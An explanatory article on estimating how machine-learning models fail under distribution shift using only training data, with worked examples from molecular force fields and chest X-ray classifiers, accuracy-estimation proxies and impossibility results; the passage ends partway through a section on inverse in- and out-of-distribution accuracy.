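# Predicting out-of-distribution failure from the training set alone

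## What is out-of-distribution testing, and why is the test data often missing?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures how well a trained machine-learning model performs on inputs that come from a different process than its training data. A hospital may adopt a model that was trained to read chest X-rays at another hospital. A chemist may fit a model of molecular forces near room temperature and then need it for a simulation at 1,600 kelvin. Before relying on the model, both want to know how often it will be wrong. The direct way to find out is to collect examples from the new setting, label them with the correct answers and count the model's errors.

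Often no test examples from the new setting exist when someone has to decide whether to use a model. The evaluator has only the training set, the trained model and some held-out data of the same kind as the training set. Researchers have proposed many measures that can be computed from these materials and are meant to predict performance in the new setting. Such a measure is called a proxy, and a proxy is source-only if it uses no data at all from the new setting.

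### Training, held-out testing and distribution shift

The models discussed here learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with correct answers. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels as a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, until the average loss over the training set is small. A small training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new examples, because a model with millions of weights can memorise the ones it was trained on. Developers therefore keep some labelled data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on it, which is called held-out accuracy.

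Held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of future accuracy only if future inputs are drawn independently from the distribution that produced the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses P_tr(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y in training, and P_te(X, Y) for the joint distribution at test time. Source data come from the training distribution, and target data come from the distribution the model will meet in use. A distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ. It is a covariate shift if P(X) differs, so that different inputs occur or the same inputs occur in different proportions. It is a concept shift if P(Y | X) differs, so that the correct answer to the same input has changed. The survey adds that we must assume some limit on the shift, because no model can generalise to data that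 are nothing like its training data.

### A molecule at a higher temperature

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. The reference values come from quantum chemistry, usually from density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behaviour of the electrons. DFT is slow, and Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues note in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) that its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice the size takes about eight times as long. A neural potential takes the chemical elements and positions of the atoms and returns nearly the same energy and forces with a small fraction of the computation. Its loss is typically a weighted sum of the errors in energy and in force. Chemists use the forces to run molecular dynamics, in which a program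 moves every atom a tiny step, computes new forces with the potential, and repeats this thousands of times. An inaccurate force can push the molecule into a shape unlike anything in the training set, where the next forces may be even less accurate.

Much work on extrapolation in this field uses 3-(benzyloxy)pyridin-2-amine, or 3BPA, a flexible, drug-like molecule with three consecutive rotating bonds. In *Linear Atomic Cluster Expansion Force Fields for Organic Molecules*, Kovács, van der Oord and colleagues (2021) simulated it at 300, 600 and 1,200 K from starting points in five regions of its shape space, then used DFT to compute the energy and forces of snapshots from the simulations. The standard training set holds 500 snapshots from 300 K. *LTAU-FF* (2024), a paper on uncertainty in force-field models, counts each of the 27 atoms in a snapshot as a training point, for a total of 13,500.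 At 300 K the molecule mostly stays within one region. At 1,200 K it crosses the barriers between regions, so the test set contains many shapes that are missing from the training set. The correct energy of any given shape is the same at every temperature, so this is a covariate shift without concept shift.

The errors grow quickly with temperature. ACE, the linear model that Kovács and colleagues advocate, had a force error of 27.1 meV/Å (millielectronvolts per ångström) on held-out snapshots at 300 K, 64.3 at 600 K and 187.0 at 1,200 K. *Generalizing Abell-Tersoff bond-order potential with explicit high-order many-body correlations for robust extrapolation* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a new potential named BOBOP. Someone with only the 300 K snapshots would have had little reason to prefer either potential, because their errors were similar (25.0 for BOBOP against 27.1 for ACE).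 At 1,200 K, BOBOP's error was much smaller (118.1 against 187.0).

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023), in *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials*, trained neural potentials on the benchmark's 300 K data. They then ran 30 simulations per model at 1,600 K, each up to 6 picoseconds long, to see how long the motion stayed physically sensible. They wanted to know whether the shape of the training loss around a model's weights could predict how long it would. They chose a measure that uses only the training data because out-of-domain data are often unavailable for an arbitrary material, take a lot of computation to produce, and seldom cover all possible configurations.

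### A classifier at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen pneumonia case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York reached 0.802 on held-out images from the same hospital, 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.756 on images from Indiana.

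Part of the problem was that a model could use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, and a network could tell which of these two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. On a test set pooled from both, predicting pneumonia from the hospital's pneumonia rate alone scored 0.861. A model trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on held-out pooled data and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The held-out images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the shortcut worked equally well on them, and the held-out score did not show that the model would do worse elsewhere.

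The hospitals also labelled images differently. Mount Sinai's automatic labelling counted an image as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. The same image could therefore have a different correct label in another dataset, which is concept shift. The 3BPA example has no concept shift.

Newer systems vary in how much accuracy they lose. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, from September 2026, five model configurations trained on one hospital's images lost between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points of AUC on two outside collections. In *NeuroPlast*, from August 2026, a classifier trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 59.4%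 of the healthy patients. Its AUC was still 0.949, so much of the loss came from a decision cutoff that didn't suit the new population.

### What the evaluator has to work with

How an evaluator can deal with a shift depends mainly on the data available. With labelled target data, the evaluator can test the model directly, but still faces design questions such as which shifts to include and how to keep test data from influencing the choice of model. If the target data is unlabelled, such as X-rays from a new hospital without diagnoses, the evaluator can observe how the model behaves but can't tell when it is right.

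Other evaluators have no target data but have source data from several domains, such as three hospitals or two temperatures. They can train on all but one domain and test on the one left out, as a substitute for testing on the target. Research on domain generalisation, which aims to build models that work on unseen domains, relies on this procedure.

An evaluator with one training set from one process can do none of this directly. Yu and colleagues describe the case without test data as a search for intrinsic properties of a model or its training data, such as stability or invariance, that go with good generalisation. They judge it harder than the cases with target data. Source-only methods also differ in what they require. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) propose a proxy based on the consistency of a chest X-ray model's outputs, and object that earlier source-only measures often need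 retraining or access to the weights.

### Ranking models, estimating errors and flagging inputs

A proxy can be good at one task and useless at another. The three tasks are ranking candidate models by how well they will do on the target data, estimating whether a given model will be right 95% of the time there or 70%, and flagging, which is deciding whether to trust a model's answer on a single input. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats ranking many models on one target set and estimating one model's accuracy across many target sets as separate tasks. It also distinguishes both from OOD detection, which filters out inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

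Even if a ranking is perfect, every candidate could still be unfit for use. An accurate estimate of the average error does not show which patients the model will misjudge. A flagging method runs on inputs that arrive after deployment, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether to deploy.

Most of the evidence on proxies concerns ranking, and the usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). One ranks the n models by the proxy, ranks them again by their true target performance, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each model. Then

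ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. This example uses the results of Kovács and colleagues for six potentials. The 300 K force error is the proxy, and the 1,200 K force error is the truth. Errors are in meV/Å, and rank 1 is the smallest error.

| Model | Error at 300 K | Rank | Error at 1,200 K | Rank |
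|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 27.1 | 1 | 187.0 | 3 |
| ANI, retrained on 3BPA | 42.8 | 2 | 129.6 | 1 |
| sGDML | 46.2 | 3 | 711.1 | 6 |
| ANI-2x, general-purpose | 84.4 | 4 | 139.6 | 2 |
| GAP | 87.3 | 5 | 305.5 | 4 |
| Classical force field | 302.8 | 6 | 670.9 | 5 |

The squared differences are 4, 1, 9, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43 for the force errors. The same calculation on the energy errors gives 0.09, which is almost no relation. With only six models, a single one can change the result a lot. Without sGDML, the force figure rises to 0.70. The two ANI models are a special case because they had already been trained on millions of configurations of other molecules, but leaving both out only lowers the force figure to 0.40.

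Rank correlation ignores the size of the performance gaps between models. When a proxy swaps two models with neighboring ranks, the mistake lowers the correlation by the same amount whether the models perform almost equally or one is far worse.

### Estimators that use unlabelled target data

Unlabelled inputs from the target setting are often much easier to get than labelled ones, and many papers try to predict accuracy from them. One simple method is average thresholded confidence (ATC). A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. The evaluator first takes labelled source data that the model has not trained on and finds the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out images, t is the value that 900 of the 1,000 confidences exceed. The evaluator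 then runs the model on the target inputs. If 700 of 1,000 target confidences exceed t, the estimate of target accuracy is 70%. This calculation needs target inputs, though not their labels. Other estimators use the spread of predicted classes, or the agreement between several models, on the same unlabelled inputs, so they can't be used without target inputs either.

Their record is still a useful comparison, since a source-only proxy has less information to work with. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such estimators on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models, and counted an estimator as effective on a dataset when its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeded 0.7. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, nine of the ten were effective and ATC reached 0.951. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from new camera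 locations, none were effective. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, ATC scored 0.052 and the average over all ten was −0.248, so choosing a model by these scores would on the whole have been worse than choosing at random.

The averages are somewhat too pessimistic because one of the ten methods scores strongly negative on most of the datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, and lowers every mean. The CheXpert test also differs from a move between hospitals because its target group was women who were ill, a subgroup on which the models did worst.

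Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes such failures. In a dataset of celebrity faces where most blond people are women, standard models confidently label blond men as not blond. An estimator that infers accuracy from confidence is therefore wrong on the same images as the model. By contrast, nine estimators were effective on NICO++, where the photographs' backgrounds vary widely. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the shift being mostly covariate.

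### What a label costs

Labels for interatomic potentials take computing time to produce. OMol25, the largest recent dataset, contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of 2 to 350 atoms, about 50 on average. Levine and colleagues report that it took 6.6 billion processor core-hours, or roughly 45 per calculation. Samuel Blau, one of the project's leaders, told Berkeley Lab that the work would take 1,000 typical laptops more than 50 years. Meta did most of it on servers that would otherwise have been idle, an option few laboratories have. A test label takes as much computing time as a training label at the same level of theory for a system of the same size, and a laboratory with the capacity for another 10,000 calculations has an obvious incentive to train on them.

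In medicine, test labels are scarce because experts have little time to produce them. The Mount Sinai images came without labels, so Zech and colleagues had 405 radiology reports labelled by hand, trained a text classifier on those, and used it to label the rest. This shortcut led to the loose standard for pneumonia described above. Experts also disagree about how to read the same image. Mahbub and Biswas used a Vietnamese collection of 18,000 chest X-rays as one of their target sets and accepted only labels on which all the readers agreed. With nine disease classes that matched their source data, 5,685 images remained usable.

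### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of target inputs and the evaluator tests n of them, drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A failure that strikes once in 10,000 inputs therefore takes about 30,000 labelled cases to find. At OMol25's average cost that is some 1.35 million core-hours, spent for a good chance of observing one error. Read the other way, 30,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the rate is probably below one in 10,000.

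Such a rate matters for a potential. A simulation of 6 picoseconds in steps of one femtosecond calls the model 6,000 times. If each call had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of going badly wrong, about 45% of the runs would contain a failure. Real steps are far from independent because consecutive snapshots are nearly identical. This makes testing harder, since 30,000 snapshots from a few trajectories carry much less information than 30,000 separate ones.

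Rare conditions require even larger test sets. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. An evaluator needs about 300 pneumonia cases to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one pneumonia patient in a hundred. At Indiana's rate, finding that many cases would take more than 29,000 X-rays. With 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model's AUC in Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which includes the model's AUCs at both NIH and Mount Sinai.

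All of this assumes a single target distribution that someone can sample. In practice, many conditions vary at once. For a chest X-ray, they include the make of the scanner, the ward, the patient's age and posture, and how the hospital compresses and stores its images. Ten such factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Even if every image in the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays had a different combination, the collection would cover only about 1.1% of them.

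The count overstates the problem if the factors act separately, because an evaluator can then start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, which takes only 41 conditions. But this plan misses failures caused by combinations of factors, and the test should establish whether the model has any. Zech and colleagues found such a combination only when they looked through the images by hand. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, its images were stored with inverted brightness, and its patients had a lower rate of pneumonia. The classifier could separate the two departments without error.

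### Why one new domain need not represent the next

An evaluator with a small budget might collect a few target samples from wherever they are easiest to get. Results on those samples are evidence of how the model performs on data produced the same way. Extending those findings to other shifts requires assuming that the model fails in similar ways under each, and the available data give several reasons to doubt that assumption.

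The 3BPA results show this along a single dimension, temperature. At 600 K, ACE had the lowest force error of the six potentials, 64.3 compared with 71.7 for the retrained ANI model. At 1,200 K, the ANI model did better, with an error of 129.6 compared with 187.0 for ACE. A chemist who obtained labels at 600 K, which is a real OOD test, would have picked the wrong model for the hotter simulation. The errors also grew at different rates. Most of the increase in sGDML's error came between 300 K and 600 K, when it rose from 46.2 to 439.2, while ACE's error grew more between 600 K and 1,200 K. The chemist therefore couldn't have used a common curve to extrapolate from 600 K to 1,200 K.

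Errors can vary more across test sets when the shifts differ in kind. Levine and colleagues built several OOD test sets for OMol25, including molecular formulas absent from training, unfamiliar negative ions, and chemical reactions held out of the training data. One small baseline model, eSEN, had a force error more than four times as large on the reactions as on the new ions. The ranking of the test sets also depended on whether force or energy error was measured. Of the six sets, the model had its smallest force error and its largest energy error on the one with new molecular formulas.

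## Can a training set reveal, even in principle, how a model fails elsewhere?

A training set cannot reveal how a model fails elsewhere unless one assumes something about how the new setting relates to the old one. Two different worlds can produce the same training set, and the same model can be accurate in one and badly wrong in the other. Several assumptions make some inference possible, but training data can rarely confirm them.

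### Two worlds with one training set

Suppose every training input x lies between 0 and 1, and every label is y = x. Beyond x = 1, the rule y = x continues in world A, but changes to y = 2 − x in world B. World B is plausible because many quantities rise steadily for a while and then fall. A model that has learned y = x predicts 2 at x = 2, where the correct answer is 2 in world A and 0 in world B. The model's error is therefore 0 in world A and 2 in world B.

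Any measure that depends only on the training data and the model, such as held-out error, the spread among retrained copies, or the flatness of the training loss, has the same value in both worlds. If an evaluator estimates the error at x = 2 as e, the estimate is off by e in world A and by 2 − e in world B. The safest guess is 1, which is off by 1 in either world, even if the evaluator collects more training data between 0 and 1.

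The ranking of two models can also reverse between worlds. Suppose a second model predicts x up to 1 and 2 − x beyond it. Both models have zero error on held-out data. At x = 2, the first is better in world A and the second in world B. A proxy might rank the first model higher because its formula is simpler, but it would give the same ranking in both worlds and be wrong in one.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a general version of this. If we know only that the true function is continuous, then for any model and any number c, some world with the same training distribution makes the model's worst-case squared error at least c larger than the best achievable. World B is a mild case. If its line fell ten times as steeply after x = 1, the correct answer at x = 2 would be −9 and the model's error would be 11.

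Data from several source domains do not remove the problem. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider a developer who has data from many hospitals and discards every candidate model that does badly at any of them. Without an assumption that relates these hospitals to a new hospital, the developer cannot use the data to choose among the surviving models. If the observed populations are all identical and the new one is very different, adding more populations like those already observed does not help.

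### What the Ben-David bound requires

Learning theorists have worked out how far target error can exceed source error when the two settings are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that choose between two classes. For any classifier h in a set H of candidates,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and the divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when no classifier in H has low error on both source and target inputs.

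Held-out source data are enough to estimate the source error. Estimating the divergence also requires unlabeled target inputs, and estimating λ requires target labels. An evaluator with only source data can therefore estimate just one of the three terms, so the bound can't rule out a target error of 100%. Even with target inputs, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If H is rich enough to distinguish Mount Sinai X-rays from NIH X-rays almost without error, as the network of Zech and colleagues did, half the divergence is already close to 1.

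*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can do without the last two terms, even with unlimited unlabelled target data. In one of its examples, points are equally spaced along a line and numbered from 0. The odd-numbered points are the source data, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target data, all with label 1. The candidate classifiers assign label 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. With six points of each kind, a classifier that labels every source point correctly gets at least five of the six target points wrong. In the bound, the source error is 0, half the divergence is 1/6 and λ is 5/6. On a finer grid, the divergence shrinks towards zero, so the source and target inputs look almost the same, and λ approaches 1.

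The proof uses two possible targets, one that labels every even-numbered point 1 and another that labels them all 0. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it returns, the two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An evaluator estimating the error of a fixed classifier has the same difficulty, because the error is e for one target and 1 − e for the other.

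In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the paper that introduced the ATC estimator, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about estimating accuracy. Even an evaluator who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if assumptions about the shift determine the target labels.

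A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a model predicts illness whenever a blood test, its only input, is positive. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the model is wrong for 20% of patients. At a second hospital, 36% of tests are positive instead of 60%, and two kinds of shift could explain the drop. If a given test result still implies the same chance of illness (covariate shift), the model's error falls to 17%. If only 10% of patients are ill but the test is still positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy (label shift, a change in how common each class is), the error rises to 28%.

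### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The two-worlds example varies the world and keeps the model fixed, but equally successful training runs can also produce different models in the same world. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. How the model behaves elsewhere then depends partly on arbitrary details, such as its random starting weights.

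D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between runs. When they tested the networks on pixelated photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. Because held-out accuracy varied so little, it would have been almost no help in choosing among the 50 networks.

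In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained 20 networks of the same design on noisy samples of y = sin 4x, with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. Between 0 and 1, where there were also no training data, they agreed more closely. The training data don't determine the answer there either, so the agreement must come partly from what the networks have in common.

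Source-only proxies are more likely to help with underspecification than with the two-worlds problem. The 50 ImageNet networks have different weights, so some measurement of the networks might separate the more robust ones from the rest, whereas no comparable measurement can separate world A from world B.

### Assuming covariate shift or a limited shift

Assuming covariate shift without concept shift does not exclude either world above, because each has one fixed rule for all x. The target inputs must also be of kinds that occur in training. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) points out that predictions outside that range can be arbitrarily wrong even though the rule has not changed.

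When the inputs do overlap, the target error is a weighted average of the errors on source inputs. The weight of an input is w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Computing the weights requires target inputs, but an evaluator without them can assume an upper limit on the weights. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in the target as in the source, a model that is wrong on 4% of source inputs is wrong on at most 12% of target inputs.

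Training data can't test the covariate shift assumption, because the assumption is about target labels. Even labelled target data may not be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both source and target data, so almost any labels are consistent with the assumption. For example, to detect a difference in how two hospitals define pneumonia, both would have to label the same X-rays.

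The upper limit on w is one way to bound a shift. An evaluator could instead assume that at least 90% of target inputs still come from the training process and that the rest could be anything. With a source error of 5%, the target error is then at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. More generally, Christiansen and colleagues describe methods that look for the worst case among all test distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Under some measures of distance, only inputs that could have occurred in training are allowed, so the worst case amounts to an unfavourable reweighting of the training set. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, also allows new inputs. In each case the evaluator has to choose the maximum distance, and the training set does not show how far away the target will be.

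### Assuming a smooth function

An assumption about how quickly the correct answer can change does apply beyond the training range. Suppose the slope of the true function is never steeper than K, the model is correct throughout the training range, and the shifts break any link between the inputs and hidden causes of the outcome. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the model's worst-case squared error is then at most 4δ²K² above the best achievable, where δ is the largest distance from a test input to the nearest training input. In the example, K = 1 and δ = 1, so the limit is 4. This matches the squared error in world B, where the error is 2, apart from a small rounding of the sharp corner at x = 1.

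Pfister and Bühlmann make a stronger assumption, which in its simplest form is that the slope outside the training range stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. Since the training data in the example have a slope of exactly 1, the correct answer at x = 2 must be 2, which excludes world B. The weaker assumption, that the slope is never steeper than 1, allows any answer between 0 and 2. When the slope varies within the training range, their method gives a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the extrapolation is.

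Training data can refute a smoothness assumption by containing a slope steeper than the assumed limit, K, but can't show that the function stays smooth elsewhere. An evaluator might train a model on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and test it on inputs from 0.5 to 1, and the model would pass whether or not the function stays smooth beyond 1. Pfister and Bühlmann give an example with two simulated datasets. A straight line fits both about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but extrapolates well only for the dataset whose true relationship is linear. A similar problem can arise with interatomic potentials. When two atoms come closer together than any pair in the training set, the repulsion between them can rise much more steeply than anything the model has learned.

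### Assuming symmetries or a known family of shifts

Physical symmetries hold even far from the training data. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, and the forces rotate with it. If a potential has this symmetry built in, its error is the same in every orientation, so a test in one orientation covers them all. For a potential without it, an evaluator can rotate the training molecules and compare the outputs, which takes no new labels. The training set is enough to check whether the model obeys the symmetry, but we know from physics that molecules obey it. Rotation doesn't change a molecule's shape, so it can't turn the shapes in the 300 K simulation of 3BPA into those that appear only at 1,200 K.

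Inverting the brightness of an X-ray doesn't change the diagnosis, so a developer at another hospital could invert some held-out images to test whether a model would cope with the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

Such a test can be extended to a list of possible shifts, for example blur, noise and changes in brightness. The evaluator applies each shift to the held-out data and measures the error. The results cover those shifts, but the training set can't show whether the list is complete. With several source domains, the evaluator can instead assume that the target is a mixture of them. The model's error on the target is then a weighted average of its errors on the sources, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with errors of 5%, 8% and 12% at three hospitals will be wrong at most 12% of the time on any mix of their patients. This limit may not hold at a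 fourth hospital with a new type of scanner, because its data may not be such a mix.

We could instead assume that the domains themselves are a random sample, so that results at the observed hospitals are evidence about the next one. Dwork and colleagues show that this assumption allows guarantees for most new domains. The number of domains required grows with a measure of how varied the candidate models' patterns of success and failure across domains can be. Adding patients at each hospital doesn't make up for having too few hospitals, so an evaluator with a single source domain has a sample of only one.

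### Evidence from past shifts

The impossibility proofs give the algorithm whichever target is worst for it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, emphasise that real labels are fixed, not chosen to maximise a particular model's errors. Their method trains a second classifier to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If no simple classifier can do this, they consider low model error more likely than a very complex true labelling rule. The resulting error bounds held in nearly all of their tests.

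The method requires unlabelled target inputs, but the argument applies to source-only proxies too. If world A has probability p and world B has probability 1 − p, the model's expected error at x = 2 is 2(1 − p). The training set doesn't contain p, but a record of other problems may provide an estimate. If the line continued straight in nine out of ten comparable problems, a reasonable estimate of p is 0.9, which gives an expected error of 0.2.

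The estimate is useful only if the new problem resembles the old ones. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that anyone who relies on a method's past experimental results implicitly assumes that the conditions behind its success will hold for future shifts. They found that three earlier estimators were accurate on average but usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the model's true accuracy was lower. So a good average record was least reliable for the largest shifts. The same caution applies to STAMP, the output-consistency score that Mahbub and Biswas support with correlations across several shifts. It also applies to STAMP's error bound, which has to rest on some assumption about the target too.

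Convincing evidence for a proxy has to come from many different shifts, because a thousand models tested on one target set still cover only one shift. If a proxy succeeds on all of n shifts, drawn independently from the kinds the evaluator expects to meet, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is still 45% after five successes, and about 10% after 29, the number of datasets in ODP-Bench. Several damaged versions of the same photographs are not independent, so they provide less evidence. Researchers also have to fix the proxy's formula before they see the target results, because if they try enough formulas, some will fit past shifts by chance.

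The tests should also include models with nearly equal held-out accuracy. Otherwise a proxy could succeed just by tracking held-out accuracy, which the evaluator already has. The 50 ImageNet networks would be a demanding test, because a proxy would be unlikely to rank them correctly on pixelated photographs by tracking held-out accuracy alone.

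## How much does accuracy on held-out data already tell us?

Accuracy on held-out source data is the baseline for every other proxy. It ranks models well for many shifts, and a new proxy is worth computing only if it improves on that ranking. Held-out accuracy can also rank models poorly, and for some shifts the models with the highest source accuracy do worst on the target.

### Accuracy on the line

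Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested the models on held-out source data and on labelled target data, then plotted one accuracy against the other after a probit transform. This transform, written Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line:

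Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The slope a and offset b differ from shift to shift. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
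| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Most changes to training moved a model along the line rather than off it. R² stayed at 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2 when Miller and colleagues varied the training settings, stopped training early, or used as little as 1% of the training set.

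*Accuracy on the Line* also reports cases where source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the target images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is the level of random guessing, to 95%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added independently to each pixel, the R² between source and target accuracy was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

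A simple model shows how a line can arise. Two equally common classes have their centres at μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has a transformed source accuracy of θ·μ/σ. On the target, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise changes to γσ. The transformed target accuracy is

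(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier therefore lies near a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy gets 91.9% on the target, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%. The argument fails if someone picks Δ to lower the accuracy of particular models, which is roughly what the impossibility proofs allow.

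An evaluator can't draw such a line from source data alone, because estimating a and b requires several models with known target accuracy, and therefore labelled target data. Ranking the models by source accuracy requires no target data, and the ranking holds on the target whenever the models lie on a line with a positive slope. Miller and colleagues conclude that for such shifts, choosing the best model means choosing the one with the highest held-out accuracy. They think it reasonable to expect a line for a new shift that resembles shifts with a known line, but someone with only source data has to judge that resemblance without seeing the target.

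### Candidates with similar held-out accuracy

Source accuracy can have a high R² with target accuracy across a varied pool of models and still rank the best few poorly. Suppose the two correlate at 0.98 across a pool of weak and strong models. An evaluator then keeps only the strong models, whose source accuracies are a tenth as spread out. If the scatter around the fitted line stays the same, the correlation among these models falls to 0.44.

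Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied such a pool in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They drew 3,000 vision transformers, a common type of image network, from three large parent networks and tested them on eight variants of ImageNet. Source accuracy varied by 1.39 percentage points on average, while target accuracy varied by 3.80 points on average and by as much as 11.85. They also tested nine scores that engineers use to choose a network design without training it. The number of parameters predicted target accuracy better than the more complex scores did, so it is another easily computed baseline for a proxy to beat. Because the networks inherited their weights from the parents, the pool is less varied than 3,000 separately trained networks would be.

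The same difficulty affects interatomic potentials with similar errors at 300 K. For some ImageNet architectures with two published sets of weights, the less accurate set transfers better to new tasks.

### Higher source accuracy with lower target accuracy

If out-of-distribution accuracy falls in a line as held-out accuracy rises, choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy selects the one that does worst out of distribution. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in the Camelyon17 dataset, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the training data. Within nearly every pretrained network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution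 accuracy. The trend became much clearer when they added classifiers trained with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

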